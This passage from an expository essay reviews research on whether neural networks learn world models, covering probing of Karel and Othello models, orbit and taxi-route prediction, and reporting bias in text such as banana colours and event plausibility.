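Jin and Rinard probed the activations for the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it was facing and whether an obstacle was in front of it. They combined the accuracies for these three properties into one score, their geometric mean. A linear probe scored 63.2 and a two-layer nonlinear probe 82.3. The model might have been tracking the robot, or the activations might have held only the starting grid and a list of commands, with the probe doing the rest. To distinguish these, Jin and Rinard did the following:

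1. They kept the programs the model had written, the starting grids and the activations they had saved at each command.
2. They redefined what the commands do. In the "flip" version, turnRight and turnLeft swap meanings. In the "adversarial" version, turnRight means move, move means turnLeft, turnLeft means turnRight, and the two marker commands become turns.
3. They executed the same programs under the new definitions, which gave a new series of states for the robot.
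4. They trained a new probe to predict these new states from the old activations.
5. They compared its score with that of the original probe.

Take the program "turnRight, move", with a robot that starts out facing north on open ground:

| Definitions | After turnRight | After move |
|---|---|---|
| Original | On the starting square, facing east | One square east, facing east |
| Flip | On the starting square, facing west | One square west, facing west |
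| Adversarial | One square north, facing north | One square north, facing west |

If the activations hold only the starting grid and the words "turnRight, move", a probe can learn that turnRight means a left turn as easily as a right turn. The new probes should then do about as well as the original.

Now suppose the activations hold "one square east, facing east" and no list of commands. The flip probe needs a little extra computation to produce the mirror image. The adversarial probe has a much harder task, because the original state doesn't contain enough information to determine the adversarial one. The program "turnLeft, turnLeft, turnLeft, move" also takes the robot one square east, facing east, but under the adversarial definitions it leaves the robot on its starting square, facing south. If the model tracks the robot, scores should therefore fall slightly for the flip version and further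 for the adversarial one.

The scores for the robot's current state followed this order with all three kinds of probe:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer nonlinear | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer nonlinear | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The gap between the original and flip scores was near zero early in training, when the model kept writing the same few programs, and grew as its programs improved. Jin and Rinard also checked whether the model was just recalling grids from its training data. Every training program had at least six commands, so the data never included the result of a shorter one, but the probes also worked on states after one to five commands.

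I would put less weight on the adversarial scores than Jin and Rinard do.

Under the original definitions, the two marker commands don't affect the robot's position or direction, but under the adversarial ones every command moves or turns it. The adversarial states are therefore harder to work out, even from a perfect list of commands. The flip version is a fairer comparison because a mirror image is exactly as hard to compute as the original. The gap in that version is only 1.7 points with the strongest probe.

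That gap also shrinks to 0.4 points or less when the researchers replace the "after" grids with empty ones. Jin and Rinard point out that a probe can often get the flipped state by reflecting the original. Another possible explanation is that the "after" grids, which the original commands produced, had been helping the original probe. The experiment is decent evidence that the activations hold more than a list of commands, but the effect is modest in the fairest comparison.

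### Criteria for a world model

Kenneth Li, who led the first Othello study, and two of his co-authors later proposed criteria for a world model in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* First, a simple function, usually a linear one, must be able to compute the state from the network's activations. The world model should also be "learned", meaning that no equally simple function can compute the state from the input, and "emergent", meaning that none can compute it from the output. The "emergent" criterion excludes cases where the task itself forces the network to represent something, such as when a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative represents whether they are positive. Finally, a world model is "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on it in the predicted way.

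| Criterion | Othello-GPT | Karel model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple to read from the activations | Yes, with a linear probe | Only partly with a linear probe, better with nonlinear ones |
| Learned | Yes for whose disc is on a square, but the list of moves directly shows which squares are empty | Probably, given the results with redefined commands |
| Emergent | Probably, since different boards can allow the same legal moves | Probably, since the next command reveals little about where the robot is |
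| Causal | Yes, though late in the game the board doesn't explain everything | Unknown |

The last cell is "unknown" because Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands and left the activations alone. Although they call their method an intervention, it isn't a causal intervention on the model, so their results don't show whether the model would write a different program if its representation of the robot's position changed.

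These criteria cover only states, so a network could meet all of them without representing the rules by which the state changes. Li and colleagues leave actions and their effects to future work.

### Rules as well as positions

There is some evidence that Othello-GPT also represents changes to the board. Nanda and colleagues could read from its activations which discs the latest move had flipped. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of these discs, the network's predictions shifted toward the moves that would be legal if the disc hadn't been flipped, and errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

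Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tested the network's command of the rules more directly. They sorted illegal moves into three kinds: playing on an occupied square, playing where no discs would be trapped, and playing where only the opponent could. Linear probes separated legal from illegal moves and distinguished the three kinds. This result is less impressive than reading the board, because training already rewards the network for giving legal moves a high probability, so legality comes close to failing the "emergent" criterion. The network's top choice is almost always legal, but they found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1% by move 58.

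The version trained on championship games is much less reliable. Cao and colleagues report that Keyon Vafa and co-workers found this version can treat the same board differently depending on which moves led to it. When Vafa's team replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. A model can evidently predict familiar games well without having recovered the underlying rules.

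In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) tested the championship version on games of random legal moves. It chose a legal next move 95% of the time on average, but only 88% after 15 moves. They also used its attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, to infer which earlier moves each move depended on. The model was more likely to choose a legal move when this pattern of dependence was clear.

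It is hard to say why the championship version does worse. Strong players avoid many legal moves, so its training games covered a narrower range of positions, but it also had less than a hundredth as many games to learn from.

### Separating a word from the thing it names

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, used transcripts of conversations between young children and adults. These are closer to ordinary language than Othello moves or Karel commands, which don't describe a scene. The transcripts include notes on what was happening, such as a child taking a book from her mother. Wu and colleagues gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. "Book" in a note and "book" in speech were as different to the model as "book" and "horse", so it had to learn any connection between them.

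They tested 100 nouns. For each noun, they compared the probability of the spoken word after a note that mentioned the same thing with its probability after a note that mentioned something else:

Gain = average of log [P(spoken "book" | note with "book") / P(spoken "book" | note with another noun)]

A positive gain means the matching note makes the spoken word more likely. The gain grew steadily in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It barely grew in LSTMs, an older type that compresses everything it has read into a running summary.

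The model could get this gain just by learning that the two tokens often appear near each other. To see how much of the gain co-occurrence explained, Wu and colleagues counted how many 512-token stretches of training text contained both forms of each noun, then used the logarithm of that count to predict the noun's gain. In transformers, the R-squared of this prediction rose sharply early in training and then fell, while the gain kept growing. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models rely first on co-occurrence and later on something richer.

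This is suggestive, but R-squared measures only how well the counts explain differences between nouns. Once a model has learned even the rarer nouns well, the counts might stop predicting which nouns gain the most, even if the model learned all of them from co-occurrence. The test also covers only direct co-occurrence between the two forms of a word. Indirect associations through other words can carry a lot of information, as we saw when the months stayed in order.

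Their causal evidence is stronger. They identified attention heads, the units that make up attention, that carried information from the noun in the note to the point where the model predicts the spoken word. When they switched these heads off, the word's surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability) rose from 4.77 to 5.62, but it barely changed (4.76) when they switched off the same number of random heads. So the model does use the note to predict the word. They found a similar but weaker pattern when they replaced the notes with images.

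### Complete and accurate records

Othello-GPT's training data list every move of every game in order, and every Karel example shows the true result of its program. In the formula for how events become text, the reporting rate is 1 and each state has one fixed wording, so a model that takes the record at face value will be right. These experiments can show that a model tracks a hidden state, but not that it could recover that state from selective human reports.

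The championship games are selective in one sense, because strong players don't choose moves at random, but that selection comes from how the games were played, not how they were recorded. The children's transcripts do involve reporting practice, since somebody decided which actions to note, but Wu and colleagues had no independent record of the scenes to compare with the notes.

Li and colleagues came closest to testing whether a network can separate how games are played from which games are reported when they deleted every game that began with C5 from the training data. This set the reporting rate for a quarter of the possible games to zero, and the network still learned to play legally. But a network trained on the remaining games should give C5 a probability close to zero as an opening move, whether players never chose it or somebody deleted the games in which they did. Knowing the rules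 wouldn't help the network tell which had happened, because C5 is a legal opening in both cases.

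## Planetary orbits and street routes: good predictions without the underlying laws

A network can predict a complete and accurate record almost perfectly without having learned the rules that produced it. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Later in the century, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also explains tides and falling apples. A forecaster can use either Kepler's ellipses or Newton's law to predict where Mars will be next month, so a correct forecast doesn't show which one they used.

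Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer trained to predict planetary orbits learns Newton's laws. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, recorded the positions at regular intervals, and turned them into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. On systems it hadn't seen, its predictions had an R-squared above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet hadn't moved.

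### The inductive bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is the kind of answer it tends to pick when the data allow several. A physicist who sees a few measurements of a new quantity in a solar system will guess that it depends on masses, distances and velocities. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that has learned Newton's laws should generalise in the same way. Their inductive bias probe checks how a model generalises from a little new data, whereas the probes in earlier sections read activations.

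The simplest version uses a line of five positions. A sequence of moves (left, right or stay) starts at position 1, and the state is wherever it ends. The test goes as follows:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 sequences, each paired with the label of its final position.
3. Use the copy to predict labels for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 copies.

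The researchers then compare pairs of sequences across all the copies:

R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

R-IB measures whether the model respects the state, and D-IB whether it distinguishes one state from another. Suppose four copies gave these predictions:

| Sequence | Final position | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
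| Right, right | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, stay, right | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first two sequences end in the same place, and three of the four copies make the same prediction for both, so R-IB is 0.75 for this pair. The first and third end in different places, and two copies make the same prediction for both, so D-IB is 0.5. This is the highest expected value of D-IB, because two random labels match half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

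With five positions, the transformer always chose legal moves but scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. An LSTM, the older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The models were more likely to confuse positions that allow the same next moves, as the three middle positions do. A model with a low score can still have learned something useful. In Othello, training on games left the transformer's R-IB unchanged, but its accuracy at judging which colour had more discs rose from 75% to 96%.

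Orbits have continuous states, so exact matches are no use. Here each of the 100 small datasets used a different weighted sum of the numbers in the Newtonian state (relative position, relative velocity and masses) as the quantity to predict. For two inputs x and x′, the score is

I(x, x′) = −average over copies of [prediction for x − prediction for x′]²

A score near zero means that the copies make similar predictions for the two inputs. Vafa and colleagues calculated the same score for an "oracle", a simple predictor that receives the true state. They grouped pairs of inputs by the oracle's score and averaged the transformer's score within each group. The two scores would match if the transformer generalised from the Newtonian state, but they did not. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

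### Five samples, five laws of gravity

Newton's law says that the force between two bodies is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, and used a program that searches for a short formula to fit the predictions. They did this for five samples of systems and got five formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions of an oracle.

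A formula search returns a formula even when it is given noise, so the five formulas are good evidence that the transformer's predictions follow no simple law, but weak evidence that it contains five different laws. The oracle also had the advantage of being given the masses. A small planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so nobody could work out the force on it from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and got another nonsensical formula.

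They ran a small test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each prompt, they gave the model 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most predictions for the other positions were poor, even though such models can easily recite Newton's law. Better models have since replaced all three, but the test illustrates how a model can know what people write about a law without applying it.

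### Making forces appear

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure and found three things to change. The first was the bins. Each bin starts training with its own random vector, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. In the model that Vafa and colleagues had released, a linear probe could recover a coordinate from its bin's vector with an R-squared of only 0.86, and points on a circle came out as fuzzy clouds. It is hard to compute a force from a distance on a map this poor. In small experiments with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that

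1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Using fewer bins helps, and so does giving the network the coordinates as plain numbers.

With plain numbers, small errors also built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, plain numbers gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

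The network still preferred Kepler. When it could see the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape and orientation of the ellipse with an R-squared of about 0.998, and the force with about 0.9. Liu and colleagues then let it see only the last two positions, and the result reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. Over a short time step Δt,

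next position ≈ current position + (current position − previous position) + acceleration × Δt²

The input already contains everything on the right-hand side of the equation except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them, which gave more accurate long-range predictions because it is less sensitive to noise. Training rewards accuracy, so it did not favour using Newton's laws over fitting an ellipse.

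This is good evidence that an ordinary transformer can represent forces, but much weaker evidence that it has learned dynamics it could apply elsewhere. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes and didn't repeat the inductive bias test. Their simulated stars all had the same mass, which made the force depend only on the planet's position and so easier to learn than in the original experiment. They also supplied an important part of Newton's theory themselves by limiting the network to two positions.

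Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, came closer to testing whether such changes help on a new task. They kept the bins and next-token prediction, then fine-tuned each model on 25 force measurements per orbit and scored the predicted force directions by cosine similarity to the true ones. The plain model averaged 0.337. Another version averaged 0.544; it used positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its own activations for a planet would change from one step to the next. That is a real improvement, but the model still captures gravity poorly, and the comparison comes from a single training run of each model.

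Christou and colleagues also trained a model to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five runs, its average squared error in position was 0.14, compared with 0.86 for the plain model, although it didn't use its angular momentum output when forecasting. Part of the benefit may have come from the velocities and masses needed to calculate the training labels. When both versions received these as inputs, the model trained to output angular momentum did better in only three of five runs.

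### Taxi routes and detours

In an earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that models could predict street routes extremely well but fail in unfamiliar situations. They took the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contained an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one model on 2.9 million shortest paths, another on 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, which allow for varying traffic, and a third on 91 million random walks.

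All three almost always chose a legal next turn, and the first found the true shortest path for 97% of new origin-destination pairs. But checking whether moves are legal can be a very weak test. Suppose players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the grid, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

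Vafa and colleagues therefore compared different routes to the same intersection. If two rides are at the same place and have the same destination, any continuation that is legal for one is legal for the other. On a score where 1 is perfect, the shortest-path model got 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. The researchers also introduced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of rides that stayed valid:

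| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

When the detour was always the legal turn that the model rated least likely, the last figure for random walks fell to 51%. Vafa and colleagues tried to draw a street map from the routes that the random-walk model generated. The map needed flyovers and streets that ran in impossible directions, and they concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true map.

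For the random-walk model, this conclusion was wrong, or at least too strong. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could identify 99.6% of intersections from the model's activations with at least 90% accuracy. Given the activations and a possible turn, linear probes also found the next intersection 89% of the time, even for starting points left out of the probes' training. So the model represents both where the taxi is and how turns change its position. Beckmann and colleagues then replaced the represented position with an intersection next to the destination. The model chose the right turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they used random intersections.

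Beckmann and colleagues traced the errors to overlap between the directions that the model uses to represent intersections. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the true position weakens, and the model can act as if it were at another intersection, where different turns are legal. Such positions make up 0.1% of those in ordinary rides but 5.4% of those in the rides used to draw the map, and repeated detours also produce them. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the true position after every move, success on the hardest detour test rose from 63% to 72%. Losing track of position explains some of the failures, but many remained after the fix.

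The same methods found no comparable map in the other two models. Only 12.7% of intersections passed the 90% mark in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy one. The amount of data is unlikely to be the main reason. The noisy model had ten times as many rides as the shortest-path model, and the same size and design as the random-walk model, but it almost always failed on the hardest detours. Random walks contain many examples of what happens after a wrong turn, which are rare in shortest paths.

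### A question of training

The orbit and taxi experiments suggest that transformers can learn dynamics, but next-token training often rewards other methods that predict equally well. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, give one reason. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so it has little need to summarise the past as a compact state and update it by a consistent rule. They added a second training goal, in which a small network predicts the transformer's next internal state from the current one and the next token. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two otherwise similar taxi models trained on random walks, this addition raised the share of streets that probes could recover from 82% to 95%. Success on detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%, so the choice of training routes mattered far more than the extra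 goal.

The random-walk taxi model groups together intersections that allow the same moves, yet it also has an accurate map. Vafa and colleagues treated this kind of grouping as a sign that models learn which moves are legal instead of the underlying state, but the taxi results show that a model can do it and still have learned the map. The grouping even helps, because a model that mistakes one intersection for another with the same exits will still make a legal turn.

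### Why a test has to break the usual pattern

Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law predict the same path for a planet as long as nothing disturbs it, so more test data from undisturbed orbits can't distinguish them. Their predictions can differ after a disturbance. If a collision raised the speed of a planet on a circular orbit by 42%, the planet would exceed escape velocity and never return. An ellipse fitted to its last 100 positions, nearly all from before the collision, would still predict a return, while Newton's law predicts the escape using only the planet's new position and velocity.

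*Do-JEPA* (2026) draws the same distinction for models that plan actions. The training data show what happened after the actions that were taken, but planning requires predicting what would happen after different ones. If a hidden cause affects both the actions in the data and their apparent results, a model can attribute the results to the wrong cause and still predict the data well.

A model can also encode the current state and still answer the planner's question wrongly. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested three models trained on video of a simulated running robot. A probe could recover the robot's speed from their internal states with an R-squared of about 0.6. But when Vakalis changed the motor commands, the models' predictions of how the speed would change had an R-squared between −6.3 and −3.4, far worse than predicting no change. A second type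 of model had an R-squared close to zero.

A model can also fail in unfamiliar situations for reasons unrelated to the rule under test, as happened on the long taxi rides. Beckmann and colleagues found that a single forced turn disturbed the model's internal position no more than an ordinary turn did, and that the problem came from forcing many turns in a row. A fairer test of the street map would therefore force one unexpected turn early in a short ride, so that the usual route no longer works but the distance and length stay within the range of the training data.

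## Colours, everyday events and photo captions: what people leave unsaid

People writing for one another omit most of what they know, whereas a list of Othello moves or taxi turns leaves nothing out. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, showed that this makes word counts a very misleading record of what happens. In Google's counts of short phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. Adding "inhaled" and "exhaled" brings the total for breathing to only about 1.9 million. People wrote "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time", and mentioned somebody's head 400 times as often as somebody's spleen.

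For crashes, Gordon and Van Durme could compare the counts with real frequencies. The table shows US figures for 2006 and the number of times phrases such as "plane crash" or "car accident" appeared in the web text. The last column gives mentions per crash.

| | Crashes | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
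| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The web text covers crashes from many years and countries, and thousands of people may write about the same one, so the last column isn't a reporting rate. It does show that mention counts are a poor guide to risk. A reader who went by mentions alone would think plane crashes were more than twice as common as motorcycle crashes, when there were over a thousand motorcycle crashes for each plane crash.

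### Why people don't mention breathing

Gordon and Van Durme call this mismatch reporting bias and trace it partly to the maxim of quantity, a rule of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice described in 1975. Under this rule, speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Everybody knows that people breathe, so a writer who mentions it wastes the reader's time. For the same reason, people talk about "a man with one leg" but not "a man with two legs", and reports of suicide bombings usually don't say that the bomber died.

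The maxim doesn't explain everything, because people also write about what interests them. A report on a forest fire will list the houses that burned down, even if readers expected them to burn, but it won't mention the chipmunks. People also leave out unusual facts that are trivial, such as a scratch on someone's left arm. Some knowledge is so basic that people rarely state it, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once.

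Someone who understands these habits can use them to recover what the writer left out. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break, and "The tree had no branches" implies that most trees have them. Gordon and Van Durme recommended that programs look for such sentences instead of counting plain statements. Text therefore contains evidence about unremarkable facts, but a learner can use it only by knowing why people mention things.

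### The colour of a banana

Researchers test whether a model has learned the facts or only how people write about them by comparing its answers with how often phrases occur in a corpus and with what people judge to be true. The comparison is informative only when the phrase frequencies and people's judgments point to different answers. If writers mostly mention red strawberries and strawberries are mostly red, a model's answer of "red" could reflect either the writing or the facts.

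Bananas work better. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, found that "green banana" is 332% more frequent in Google Books than "yellow banana", which makes it about 4.3 times as common. They turned such counts into probabilities:

P(colour | object) = count of "colour object" / total count of the object with any colour

If green and yellow were the only colours, this would imply an 81% probability that a banana is green. If nine in ten bananas are actually yellow, writers would have to be about 39 times as likely to mention the colour of a green banana as that of a yellow one to produce that figure. A model that answers "green" is following the corpus rather than agreeing with people, who answer "yellow".

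Paik and colleagues asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours. They sorted the objects into 198 with one typical colour (such as carrots), 208 with a few (such as apples) and 115 that can be any colour (such as shirts). In Google Books, a colour word came before 5.6% of mentions of the first group, 9.7% of the second and 20.3% of the third. As Grice's maxim predicts, people name a colour less often when the reader can guess it.

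The language models they tested, which had at most 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), did no better than the Google Books counts. Picking each object's most frequent colour in Google Books gave the right answer for 43.9% of the single-colour objects, and the best model, RoBERTa, got 42.9%. The models' rankings of the colours correlated more closely with the Google Books rankings (0.63 on average) than with the human ones (0.40). Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can learn. A model trained on both images and text did better.

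### From breathing to murder

Shwartz and Choi had already found a similar problem with actions in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020). They estimated from published statistics that an American takes about 660 million breaths in a lifetime and has a 1 in 229 chance of dying by murder. They had three models complete sentences such as "The person is ___" and compared the scores for different verbs. The table shows each action's share of the total score across 20 actions, with "killed" counted as murder.

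| | Breathing | Being murdered |
|---|---|---|
| Real frequency | 24% | 0.00000000016% |
| Google's phrase counts | 0.35% | 3.0% |
| BERT | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| RoBERTa | 0.81% | 7.9% |
| GPT-2 | 0.03% | 0.13% |

BERT and RoBERTa gave breathing a larger share than the corpus did, but they also overstated the frequency of murder even more. Shwartz and Choi measured the distance from the real frequencies with KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The corpus scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77, so all three models were further from the real frequencies than the corpus was. The models also sometimes gave everyday events melodramatic outcomes. For example, GPT-2 continued a prompt about a man turning on a faucet with his blood spraying everywhere.

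This is weak evidence that the models had false beliefs about breathing. A model's score for a word mostly reflects how often people write it, as in Wagner and Abend's coin example, and Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that the score doesn't estimate how often something happens. The divergence from the corpus is more informative because it shows that the models were poor even at reproducing how people write, at least in Google's sample.

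### Larger models and the right answer

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the more direct colour test with much larger models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*. They used prompts such as "It is known that most bananas have the color" and recorded the probability of each of the 11 colours as the next word. RoBERTa had ranked green highest for a very similar prompt.

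The table gives the results when the prompt also included five other objects with their colours. Accuracy is for the single-colour objects, and the correlations are for all 521 objects. OpenAI didn't publish the sizes of the GPT-3 models, so the sizes in the table are estimates.

| | Parameters | Accuracy | Correlation with people | Correlation with Google Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books counts | – | 43.9% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
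| GPT-3 Ada | 350 million | 19.7% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 53.5% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 82.3% | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 53.0% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 73.2% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 80.8% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The larger models' answers agreed more with people's, while their agreement with the phrase counts levelled off or fell slightly. The smallest GPT-3 model matched neither very well, so part of the improvement is that larger models can do the task at all. But the largest models were right about nearly twice as many single-colour objects as they would have been by choosing the colour with the highest phrase count, so they can't have been copying the most common phrase.

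Even these scores understate how well the models did. Liu and colleagues looked at ten random errors by the largest PaLM model on single-colour objects, and nine were debatable, such as answering that mangoes are yellow when the crowdworkers had put orange first. Only one answer, that a picnic basket is red, was clearly wrong. The sample is too small to estimate the true error rate precisely, but the test was probably close to its ceiling in 2022, so it is of little use for comparing today's models.

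It is less clear how the models learned the right colours. They might have inferred them from hints like "The tree had no branches", or memorised a few sentences that state the colour outright. Liu and colleagues also point out that Google Books isn't the text the models trained on, and that they counted only short phrases. A longer passage might establish a banana's colour without putting "yellow" next to "banana".

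The wording of the question seems to have helped. When Liu and colleagues changed "most" to "few" in the prompt, GPT-3's accuracy, still scored against the typical colour, fell from 55.5% to 22.5%, and with "no" it fell to 14.0%. If writers use "most" mainly when they describe what is typical, the word would steer a model away from sentences about one unusual banana. The model would then give the right answer without separately representing what people tend to mention. To test whether it does represent this, a researcher would also have to ask whether "yellow banana" or "green banana" is more common in books. A model with both kinds of knowledge would answer that most bananas are yellow but that "green banana" is the more common phrase.

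### Impossible events and unlikely ones

A model can memorise a banana's typical colour, but there are too many possible events to memorise, so it has to generalise about who does what to whom. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tests this with pairs of sentences that use the same words in a different order. In some pairs one version is impossible, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In others one version is only unlikely, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". A model is right if it gives the more plausible sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5.

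The five language models scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on the impossible events, and people scored 1.00. The models scored only 0.74 to 0.84 on the unlikely events, compared with 0.95 for people. Most of the models preferred "The child scolded the principal" to "The principal scolded the child".

Kauf and colleagues suggest that reporting bias may be one reason language models distinguish possible from impossible events more reliably than likely from unlikely ones. People may well write about a child scolding a principal, but a principal scolding a child is too ordinary to mention. Almost nobody writes that a laptop bought a teacher, because that never happens. Text would then overrepresent unlikely events but not impossible ones.

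This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because Kauf and colleagues didn't count how often people had written about each event. They also give another possible reason. The verb "buy" normally needs a living subject, and a model can learn that from the grammar of ordinary sentences without knowing anything about shopping. Even a simpler program built on static word vectors and counts of which words fill which roles scored 0.90 on the impossible events, but did no better than guessing on the unlikely ones. Accuracy on the unlikely events rose steadily with model size, as it had for colours.

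The models' scores depended heavily on a sentence's exact words. If a sentence got a high probability, the version with the roles reversed usually did too, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.95. The models also gave fairly different scores to sentences that meant nearly the same thing, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer". Scores for such pairs had a correlation of at most 0.56, compared with 0.90 for people's ratings.

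### Cancelling out the popularity of a sentence

*Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, by Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), removes much of this problem by comparing the same sentence in two contexts. For example:

- Context 1: The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left.
- Context 2: The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right.
- Target 1: The piano is right of Ali.
- Target 2: The piano is left of Ali.

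A model gets full marks only if

P(target 1 | context 1) > P(target 1 | context 2)

P(target 2 | context 2) > P(target 2 | context 1)

If writers use "right of" more often than "left of", this raises both sides of the first comparison, so it doesn't affect the result. A model that ignored the contexts could score no better than 0.5, the level expected from guessing.

Across 4,374 items, the best of 20 open models scored 0.80 and people scored 0.95. The models did best on social interactions, such as whether being rude to someone means insulting them, averaging 0.86. They did worst on spatial relations, averaging 0.62, with a best score of 0.75. The models had at most 70 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are of limited use for judging current models.

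The design doesn't control for associations between a context and a target, so Ivanova and colleagues also tested static word vectors, which scored only 0.39. But the language models, unlike people, tended to do better on the kinds of items where the vectors did better, so word associations may still have contributed to the models' scores.

People were also wrong about some of the items. If a bakery is north of Chao and he turns around, it is still north of him, but participants often accepted that it was now south. A model that agreed with them would also be wrong. In the three-way comparison, human judgement is a good substitute for the facts about familiar things, such as the colour of bananas, but a worse one when the question is confusing.

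### What captions leave out of a picture

It is hard to measure what a writer omitted when we only have the text, but a photograph shows many of the facts that its caption leaves out. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, used this to study four things that people rarely mention about pictures: positions, numbers, what is absent, and what happened before or after. They studied vision-language models, which take in images as well as text and learn largely from captioned pictures.

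Grice's maxims predict all four omissions. Someone who photographs a cat to the left of a dog will probably write "a cat and a dog", because "left of" would imply that the position matters, and it might not be clear whose left they meant. Writing "a group of cats" is easier than counting six of them. Nobody writes "there are no parrots" unless someone expected parrots, and people don't mention that a ball in the air will fall because it is obvious.

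Kamath and colleagues searched several collections of captions and other training text for words such as "left of", "two", "not" and "before". Many of the matches were irrelevant, such as "jeans under $25", so they checked 100 examples of each type in each collection by hand and scaled down the counts. One collection, LAION, has about two billion images from the web with the text that website authors attached to them. The researchers estimated that 0.1% of its captions described a position, 1.7% gave a number, 0.1% used a negation and 0.2% described what came before or after. The word "black" alone appeared in 3.2% of the captions.

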